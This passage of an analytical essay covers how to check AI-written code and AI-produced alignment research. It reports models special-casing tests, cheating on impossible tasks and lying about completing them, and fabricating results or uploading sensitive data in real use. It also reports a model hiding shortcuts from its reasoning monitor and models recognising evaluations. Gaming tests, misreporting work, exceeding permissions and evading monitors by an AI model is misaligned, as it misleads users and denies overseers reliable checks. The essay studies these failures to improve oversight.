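Suppose a developer wants a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The developer supplies ten tests. The answer should be yes for 1996, 2000, 2004, 2012 and 2020, and no for 1900, 1999, 2001, 2010 and 2023.

A model could pass all ten tests with a function that answers yes for those five leap years and no for every other year. That function gets 92 of the 97 leap years from 1801 to 2200 wrong, an error rate of 23% over the 400 years.

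A programmer who was trying to write a correct function but forgot the rule about centuries would get only 1900, 2100 and 2200 wrong, compared with 92 errors in the function that passed all ten tests. The programmer's function would still fail, because the developer knew that people forget this rule and included a test for 1900.

The developer could also hide some tests from the model. Ten years drawn at random from the 400 would expose the special-casing function about 93% of the time, but the forgotten century rule only about 7% of the time, so the developer still needs the carefully chosen tests. Hidden tests also become less effective if the developer keeps training the model on their results.

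Retrying until the tests pass can favour cheating even without training. Suppose a task is so hard that the model solves it honestly in 1% of attempts, and in another 5% writes a function that passes by special-casing the tests. A user who retries until something passes has an 83% chance of getting the special-casing function. On an easy task, with the same 5% rate of cheating but honest solutions in 90% of attempts, the chance is only about 5%, because honest solutions are much more common.

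### How training changes the share of defects caught

Training against a checker changes both p, the share of artifacts that are defective, and s, the share of those defects that the checker catches. Suppose a model writes 10,000 functions, 1,000 of them defective, and the tests catch 900 of the defective ones. The developer then trains the model until only nine functions in 10,000 fail the tests. The table compares two ways this could happen.

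| | Defects the tests catch | Defects they miss | s | Pass rate | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| After training that only repairs defects | 9 | 100 | 8% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| After training that also hides 300 defects | 9 | 400 | 2% | 99.9% | 4.0% |

In both cases s falls sharply, because training removes the defects that the tests can catch and leaves the rest. A low s is therefore not by itself a sign of cheating. The harm comes from the 300 defects that training has changed so that the tests miss them, for example by teaching the model to special-case the tests.

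A company that still believed the tests caught 90% of defects would infer from nine failures that the model had made ten mistakes and that one had passed the tests. If training had hidden 300 defects, the number that passed would actually be 400. To check whether training had hidden defects, the company could have experts thoroughly examine 300 of the accepted functions. They would find about three defects if training had only repaired code, and about 12 if it had also hidden those 300.

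### Cheating on impossible tasks

Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because someone has to work out how each passing program works. Testers therefore also use coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating.

Anthropic reports such tests in the system cards it publishes with its models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one card, compares Claude Mythos Preview with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Reward hacking means earning a task's reward without doing what its designers wanted. The testers ran each evaluation with and without an instruction not to cheat, and also gave the model impossible tasks in which it operates a computer through its graphical interface.

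| Model | Task | Cheating rate, ordinary instructions | Cheating rate, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling Opus 4.6 not to cheat did not reduce its cheating rate on the computer tasks, so a user can't assume that such an instruction works without measuring its effect. Mythos Preview cheated less and responded better to the instruction, but progress has been uneven. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 under default instructions, no better than Opus 4.6.

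Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's Latest Model GPT-5.5 Tops Leaderboards*. These figures measure false reports, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. A model can cheat on a test and admit it, or write failing code without cheating and then lie about the result.

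These rates are most relevant to tasks near the limit of a model's ability. They don't carry over to ordinary work, where a model can usually pass the tests by solving the problem. Bowkis and colleagues write that reward hacking and overselling appear to get worse on harder tasks. Honest solutions are also scarce on those tasks, and selection does the most damage there.

There is some evidence from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, the version called Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI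 describes the absolute number as low. At that rate, a company that gives the model 10,000 tasks a month would have about 25 such incidents.

Developers can try to prevent cheating by repairing the training tasks that reward it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to do this, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A buyer who knew how well a developer had done this would have useful evidence about the process, because these repairs affect how many defects training hides.

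### Would maintainers accept the code?

Tests can also miss problems when nobody has cheated. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, uses automated tests to decide whether a model has solved each one. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examines whether the people who maintain those projects would accept the solutions. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.

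METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and had them review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its solutions approved would score 50%.

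With this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their solutions than when automated tests did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the change broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

A maintainer may reject working code because it would be hard to maintain, which the tests never covered, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing code gave wrong answers. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

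The study is only weak evidence about optimisation pressure. If developers had trained their models to pass tests at the expense of everything else, test scores would rise faster than maintainers' approval. METR found a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

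Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request often check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it examined, perhaps because people had already screened the benchmark for such tests. Training on overly strict tests could still do harm, because it rewards a model for guessing what the test's author had in mind.

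### When reviewers can't keep up

Most companies have people review code in addition to testing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to this review at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

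The company met its goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%, though they can't determine the exact size of the effect because developers chose when and how much to use it. The changes also got larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

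The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more reviewing in total. But the number without one rose from about 61 to 245.

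The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, as did the share that needed later fixes, which is some evidence that the new arrangement worked. But the number of reversals roughly tripled along with the number of changes. Developers also reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, so if thinner review let more subtle defects through, some would not yet have appeared by April 2026. He and colleagues also warn that a steady rate of accepted changes is weak evidence of quality, because the review that decides what to accept had changed.

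The trend extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. The typical rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for the AI changes and to 46% for the others. Some of the others may also have involved AI, since its use doesn't always leave a trace.

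An automated reviewer could catch more defects than a tired person who approves changes without comment. But a company that replaces human reviewers with an automated one needs to measure s again, using the kinds of defects its models now produce. If it also trains or selects its coding model on the automated reviewer's approval, that approval is subject to the same optimization pressure as the tests.

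### Programs with proofs

A stronger check is to require a proof that the program meets a formal specification. In languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean, a programmer can state what a function must do for every input, and a verifier accepts the function only with a valid proof. The special-casing leap-year function would fail because nobody can prove that it gives the right answer for 2024. If the verifier is sound, training against it cannot teach a model to pass with code that violates the specification.

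AI models could do a fair amount of this work in 2025. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates aren't directly comparable because the problems differed between languages, though Dafny does automate more of the proof. Models have improved greatly since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, compared with 11 days in September. That is mathematics rather than software, but producing verified programs also largely involves writing formal proofs.

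As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input. Without that requirement, a model trained to satisfy the verifier might write the empty-list function because it is easy to prove correct, though a person asked to sort a list would not.

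New code, unlike translated code, has no original program to serve as the specification, so someone has to write down everything that matters. The leap-year specification is almost as long as the function, and its author could forget the century rule just as a programmer could. A verifier would then accept a function that omits the rule and reject a correct one.

Verified code can also fail because of the software around it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that run across several computers, all proved correct by their developers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary with unverified software, such as code that handles files and network messages, and others were in the specifications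 and the verification tools. As with CompCert, the proofs had clearly helped, but the whole systems still needed ordinary tests.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If the output check is weak, a company can look for evidence of how the model wrote the code. When a model special-cases a test, its written reasoning often shows this. A person or another model can read that reasoning, much as a drug manufacturer reads the temperature record of a steriliser.

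Optimisation pressure can spoil this evidence too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

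A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would therefore have caught about 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the associated features, the number the monitor missed roughly quadrupled. A company that counted only mentions of cheating would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which training had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The main result comes from one small run outside any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

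Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not exist yet. A model with this ability could leave a shortcut out of its reasoning if it had another reason to.

Tests of a model's general behaviour have a related weakness, because the model may recognise them as tests. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that this recognition appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate,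 a user can't tell how far the audit results apply to ordinary work.

### Signed build records

Some process evidence doesn't depend on anything the model writes. When a build service turns source code into a finished program, it can produce a signed record that identifies the exact source code, the service and the program file. The record identifies the file by its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A user can compute the hash of a downloaded program, compare it with the one in the record and check the signature. SLSA, an open standard for software supply chains, describes what these records should contain.

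If the checks succeed and the build service is trustworthy, the user knows where the program came from and that nobody has altered it since. The record is not evidence that the program is correct, because a build service would also sign a record for the special-casing leap-year function.

The XZ Utils attack of 2024 shows both the value and the limits of this evidence. An attacker who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems use, hid a backdoor in it. A script needed to activate the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public source code. A record of how the archive was made could have exposed that difference. But the attacker had put the rest of the backdoor in the public source code, disguised as test files, and a valid record could have covered those files without indicating a problem.

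A company could also record which model version wrote each AI-written change. If it later discovered that one version special-cased tests, it could find and recheck that version's code, as a drug manufacturer uses batch records to recall a faulty batch. This requires reliable records from the start. He and colleagues studied a company that labelled its AI-written changes, but they warn that the label may miss some AI assistance or attribute it wrongly.

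## Automated alignment research: the proposals and the objections

Much research on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend, is experimental. Carlsmith cites a study in which researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that they became notably misaligned, and another that traced how a model worked backwards to a false answer. Other alignment research consists mainly of arguments, such as those about how a system much more capable than people might behave. Nobody can yet test a claim about how to control AI systems that don't exist, whereas a developer can test a program in seconds and a drug company can eventually find out whether a molecule helps patients.

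Carlsmith wants AI to do alignment research because there may be a lot of it to do and little time. If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety depends on a few people, they will not keep up. He thinks developers should first aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an idea he takes from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. An alignment MVP is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, because an aligned superintelligence could do the research too.

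In 2023 OpenAI formed a team around this idea. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes the team's plan, within four years, to build a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Any plan like this depends on being able to tell whether the AI's research is good, and people disagree about how to do that.

### Is research easier to check than to produce?

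*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) relies on output assurance. Leike argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people can leave most of the research to AI and spend their time checking it. For example, most buyers can tell which of two smartphones is better, though few could build one. Leike thinks academic research is similar. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 hours (four reviews of three hours each). Yet two committees judging the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

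The 77% agreement between committees is less impressive than it sounds, because committees reject most papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still agree 62.5% of the time. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement means the second committee would reject about 46% of the papers that the first accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since they may share a mistaken view. Leike is right that the reviews contain information, but his principle is about how much effort a check takes, and an easy check can still miss many defects.

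Leike replies that people can throw away any research they can't evaluate rigorously. A weak checker would then make the AI less useful without making it dangerous, as long as people know when they can't evaluate something. AI can also help with the checking. In one experiment, people who read an AI model's criticisms of a piece of work found 50% more flaws than people working alone. Leike adds that if nobody can recognise good alignment research, the problem exists without AI too, because a human researcher who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else.

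He accepts that the principle has exceptions. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he mentions that signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. He also warns in his 2022 post that work designed to fool a reviewer may be much harder to check than ordinary work.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the exceptions are much more common than Leike suggests. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he gives the example of programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth argues that people think checking is easier because they have in mind problems whose solutions are easy to check.

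A commenter on the post replied that users don't have to accept every program that halts. They can ask for one that obviously halts, and send back anything they can't follow. Certifying algorithms work on the same principle, because the generator has to supply an answer in a form the checker can handle. The reply seems right about halting, but the approach depends on users noticing when they don't understand something. Someone reading a research paper with a subtle mistake may feel that everything is clear.

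The discussion then turned to secure software. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out. The same commenter therefore expects AI critics to help, and reported that people could quickly recognise the flaws in entries to a contest for deceptive code once somebody had explained them. Another participant objected that this only helps people find problems one at a time, so after fixing every flaw the AI mentions, they still don't know whether any remain.

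This last objection shows how AI critics differ from certifying algorithms, which supply a certificate with either answer. An AI critic can supply something like a certificate when a research paper is wrong, by pointing to the mistake, but finding no mistake does not certify that the paper is right. How strongly it suggests the paper is right depends on what share of mistakes the critic finds, which someone has to measure.

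### A client who doesn't know what to ask for

Wentworth (2023) also argues, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, that when people ask AI to solve alignment, their own ignorance will limit the results more than any weakness of the AI. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The client can't tell that the request is impossible and so can't judge any answer to it.

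Suppose someone asks an early language model whether people would be happy with the results of its plan, and it answers yes. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their manager decides to trust the answer. But the model was only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer had no connection with the plan's results. The team ruled out deception but didn't think of this problem, and they have no reason to try again because they don't know anything went wrong. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

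He makes the same point about ordinary shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which explains his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He writes that if he investigated almost any object in his house, he would find faults he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. One commenter had the opposite experience and usually discovered good design ideas when learning more about popular products. The commenter added that a buyer only needs a product that improves their life, even if it could be better.

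That standard is reasonable for a keyboard, and probably for most research papers, since later work can correct their mistakes. It is much less adequate for deciding whether to release a powerful AI system that may be impossible to stop. Leike and Wentworth can therefore both be right about different tasks. People can probably get useful alignment research from AI with reviewers who catch most mistakes, but they may need far better evidence before acting on it.

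A review of Wentworth's 2023 post defends outsourcing under some conditions. The reviewer notes that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and that developers could train AI to explain its work as clearly as possible. They would have to proceed slowly and build strong safeguards, some of which nobody yet knows how to make. Wentworth advises researchers to learn more about aligning very capable systems, since even a partly informed client makes fewer mistakes. He still thinks there is a significant chance that AI will successfully do most alignment work, though he doesn't expect this to be the usual result.

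Training makes the problem worse. A commenter on Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, argues that developers who optimise for research that looks promising to a reviewer also reward research that fools the reviewer. The same optimisation pressure leads coding models to special-case tests.

### Metrics, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith partly resolves the dispute by distinguishing kinds of research according to how people can judge them. The table gives examples from alignment.

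| How people judge the work | Example | How well they have done it |
|---|---|---|
| A number goes up or down | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests | Easiest to judge |
| Experiments and formal methods | Testing whether a weak model can train a stronger one | Good record in science and mathematics |
| Only thinking and arguing | Deciding whether an untested plan would keep a superintelligence safe | Weak record, with lasting disagreement |

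Carlsmith calls the work in the last row conceptual research. The name refers to how people can evaluate the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Philosophy does count, and so does long-range forecasting, because nobody knows the correct answer when they need to judge the forecast.

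He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work. Researchers can run experiments on a model much faster than on living organisms, and can examine or change any part of it. Companies that want AI to do biology or improve AI itself also need ways to judge research, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems. But their mistakes usually do less harm. A company can retry a training run that a bad idea ruined, while a mistake in a dangerous model's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that it is safe enough for a particular use, may do permanent harm.

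The boundary between the rows is less clear in practice. An experiment can produce a reliable number that doesn't measure what researchers think it does. If a model gives honest answers in 1,000 test conversations, the result is easy to reproduce, but someone still has to decide what it implies about conversations in which lying would benefit the model. Carlsmith responds that further experiments can usually test such interpretations. They can test many of them, but not claims about systems that researchers can't yet build or safely test.

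### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

Carlsmith turns to process evidence when output checks are weak. He treats it as a question of whether an AI's good work generalises from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

Suppose researchers can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If its accuracy drops only from 95% to 93%, this is some evidence that it will also do well at difficulty 3. The researchers can repeat the experiment with other subjects, models and training methods to learn when skills carry over.

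This is extrapolation, as in steam sterilisation, but no law like the one for heat connects success at one difficulty with success at the next. A model that has learned to find the right answer and one that has learned to write whatever a grader will accept would do equally well at difficulties 1 and 2, because graders can recognise right answers there. The two models could differ greatly at difficulty 3.

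Carlsmith therefore also wants evidence from inside the model. If researchers could tell what a model was trying to do, they could distinguish these two cases even if they couldn't solve the harder problems themselves. Even weaker tools would help if they could rule out certain kinds of deception. But this evidence would only show whether the model was trying to solve the problem, and a model that sincerely tries can still get it wrong.

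Leike is much more reluctant to rely on generalisation. He writes that people who stop evaluating what their systems do are "flying blind", because they won't know when generalisation has failed. He would have people check a random sample of a model's tasks and use the results to estimate how well it did on the rest. This is sounder than extrapolation, since the checked and unchecked tasks are of the same kind, but it works only if people can evaluate any task in the sample, with AI help if necessary. Leike and Carlsmith therefore disagree largely about how much important research people will remain unable to check.

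Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to study that question. Automated researchers could run many experiments on methods of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate alone. One such method is debate, where two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges. To test debate, researchers can choose questions with known answers, assign one AI to argue for a false answer, and see how often the judge is misled. Researchers could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.

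Conceptual research is harder to test this way because people often don't agree on the answers. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measuring whether people can find them with AI help. Researchers could also have a model forecast events that happened after its training data ended. He proposes improving the methods on such tasks and then using them on conceptual alignment research.

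The plan isn't circular, because developers don't have to do conceptual research to build an AI that does it, just as they don't have to do physics to build an AI that does physics. But they do have to decide whether to trust the AI, and Carlsmith accepts that this decision is partly conceptual, because it requires combining many different results into one estimate of risk. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can manage this for an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances.

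### Why experiments still need an argument

In *Automation collapse*, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine how far experiments can take a plan to use AI to help develop a method for producing safe and capable AI systems. They distinguish four levels of automation.

| Level | Who writes the method | Why people trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, with AI filling in details | They have reason to think the details can't make the method unsafe |
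| 2 | AI | The systems it produces pass experiments |
| 3 | AI | They also check the method and the reasoning behind it |
| 4 | AI | They trust the AI to know when it is right |

Irving and colleagues argue that people would still have to understand the AI's method at Level 2, even though the attraction of Level 2 is that it seems to remove this need. Suppose an AI agent invents a new way to train honest models. People design a test of 1,000 questions with known answers, and a model trained by the new method answers all of them honestly. They then want to use the model on questions that no expert can answer.

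The test results alone don't show that the model will be honest there. To be confident, people could study the agent's method and work out why it should produce honest models, which is level 3. Alternatively, they could leave the method unexamined and argue that any dishonest model the agent might produce would fail the test. That argument has to cover the agent, the resources it can use and the test itself. If it succeeds, people have in effect designed a safe procedure in which AI supplies the details, which makes this level 1 rather than level 2.

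A common reply is that the agent won't search hard enough to find methods that pass the test without producing honest models. Irving and colleagues answer that this claim also needs an argument showing how much searching is too much. They don't object to automation at level 2, which could make research much faster, but they want people to write the safety case before they start and to examine it as closely as they would the case for a method written by people.

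They also recommend looking for a version with less automation. If people have good reason to believe that an agent can find situations in which an unsafe model will misbehave, they may not need an agent that designs its own experiments. They could use a human-specified procedure to train one model to search for such situations and another to behave safely in them. This would be easier to analyse and might work with weaker models.

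One commenter restates the argument without the levels. People can learn whether a process is safe by studying its design or by running it and looking at the results, but if they rely on the results, they need a reason to believe those results are informative about safety. The commenter adds that this reason might be simple, but probably won't be if the process is heavily automated. Another commenter doubts that the levels are distinct. If people at level 1 are confident in details that AI supplied, they need some basis for that confidence, which could be experiments. Level 3 might also turn out to be the same as level 1, by the same reasoning as level 2.

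These doubts weaken the classification more than the conclusion. Every test needs an argument for why passing it matters. Drug trials rely on a short, well-established argument that random assignment makes the groups comparable and that later patients will resemble those in the trial. Alignment researchers have no equally good argument for applying results from models they can safely test to more capable models in new situations. Until they have one, Irving and colleagues seem right that experiments can't replace human judgement about safety, though experiments can still provide most of the evidence.

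### Testing the training process in simulated worlds

Kalai would provide that missing argument with statistics. In his talk, he proposes testing a training process by running it in many simulated worlds. Each world has its own artificial training data and simulated inhabitants, and a program that decides whether the resulting AI has caused a disaster. A world can run for years of simulated time, so researchers can observe consequences that would be too dangerous to test in reality.

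The guarantee follows from ordinary sampling. If researchers draw 300 worlds at random from a large collection and the process causes no disaster in any of them, they can be 95% confident that it would cause one in fewer than about 1% of the worlds in the collection. The result applies to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have come from the same collection. Kalai acknowledges this condition and argues that a wide variety of worlds is more likely to meet it than one simulation that tries to copy reality and may get it wrong.

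The proposal has an advantage over testing a finished model, which may recognise a simulation as a test if it was trained on real data. A model trained only on data from inside a simulated world would have nothing else to compare it with. But the computation required is a serious obstacle, because every simulation includes a complete training run. If researchers trained small models to save computation, they would again have to argue that the results apply to large ones. A 1% limit on the failure rate would also be far too high if failure meant losing control of AI permanently, and a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 simulations without a failure. Kalai presented the proposal as an early idea and said it needed work on efficiency before it could be practical.

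### Handing the decision to AI

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* relies more on process evidence. It proposes replacing human safety researchers with AI agents that people have good reason to trust, and having those agents deal with the problems of much more capable systems. Human researchers would have to show that the agents are trustworthy, but they would not have to solve alignment for superintelligence themselves.

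After a full handover, which Carlsmith calls "hand-off", people would no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. He distinguishes this from an alignment MVP, whose work people might continue to check. Full handover corresponds to level 4 in the collapse argument. Irving and colleagues leave that level aside because they think it requires more capable AI than most automation plans start with.

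Clymer's approach avoids asking people to judge research that is beyond them, but it makes their last decision extremely important. They would have to predict how the agents will behave on later tasks from their behaviour on tasks people understand, and the later tasks may be very different. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to use a varied population of agents that each imitate a human researcher. These agents would probably fail in slightly different ways and could correct each other's failures. This would help less if they all came from the same underlying model, since copies of a model tend to share mistakes.

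### Why errors could survive review

Bowkis, Irving and colleagues explain how such mistakes could lead people to release a dangerous system. They assume that AI agents are not sabotaging the research. Sabotage would make all of these checks less reliable.

In one plan for automated alignment research, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If many assessments each put the risk at 1%, about one in 100 of those systems should turn out to be scheming. When an assessment is good enough, people release the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

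Automated alignment research requires what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, because people reliably recognise the right answer. In the hard cases, human judgement is systematically wrong. These may include deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model, or how much a large collection of studies proves together.

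People make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to review carefully, and some of their arguments may use concepts that no person understands.

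The problem grows if agents also design the measures of success. At present, people usually choose a measure and agents try to score better on it. If an agent proposes a measure with a hidden flaw and other agents spend months optimising for it, the flaw affects all of their results.

Science has often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes this way, because the observation that exposes a mistaken assessment could be a catastrophe. Current models are weak enough that people can survive and learn from most errors, but this experience gives limited evidence about methods for models more capable than people.

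These objections are mostly arguments, not measurements, and they don't establish that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research. AI also makes some remedies more practical. A laboratory could have agents repeat ten studies under a different assumption, which human researchers would rarely have time to do, although someone would first have to identify the assumption.

### When several checks share a flaw

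An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they may all fail at once if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose half of each check's misses come from one shared flaw. In 5% of cases, the flaw makes every check miss the model. In the other 95%, each check misses it independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total miss rate at 10%. All three then miss it about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, almost entirely because of the shared flaw.

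| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 5.0% |

When the checks share the flaw, going from three to ten barely lowers the joint miss rate. Replacing one of the three with a check that lacks the flaw would cut the rate to about 0.5%, even if that check also misses 10%.

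The effect on a safety assessment is just as large. Suppose a safe model always passes, and people initially think there is a 10% chance that a particular model is dangerous. After the model passes all three checks, they would put the risk at about one in 9,000 if they believed the checks were independent. With the shared flaw, the risk is about one in 180. Each check has the same measured miss rate in both cases, so testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference.

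The shared flaw could come from the agents (which may have the same weights and training data), from biases that human reviewers share, or from assumptions made across the whole field. Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others may be unknown. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

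Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would have to trust whoever chose the papers, which might be an AI agent. Debate in its current form doesn't solve the problem either. It breaks a claim into logical steps, so a judge can reject the claim by finding one bad step. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain results, and a judge could evaluate each of them correctly and still combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from existing safety cases, where analysts map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

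They also propose an experiment in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, assisted by AI agents, tries to find the errors. If several groups of reviewers examined the same papers separately, the experiment could measure how often they all missed the same error.

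## Experiments with automated researchers

Researchers have mostly tested automated alignment research on problems where a benchmark can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark can be used to determine whether a fix works. This avoids the hard-to-supervise tasks on which Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss errors.

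### Repairing ten alignment failures

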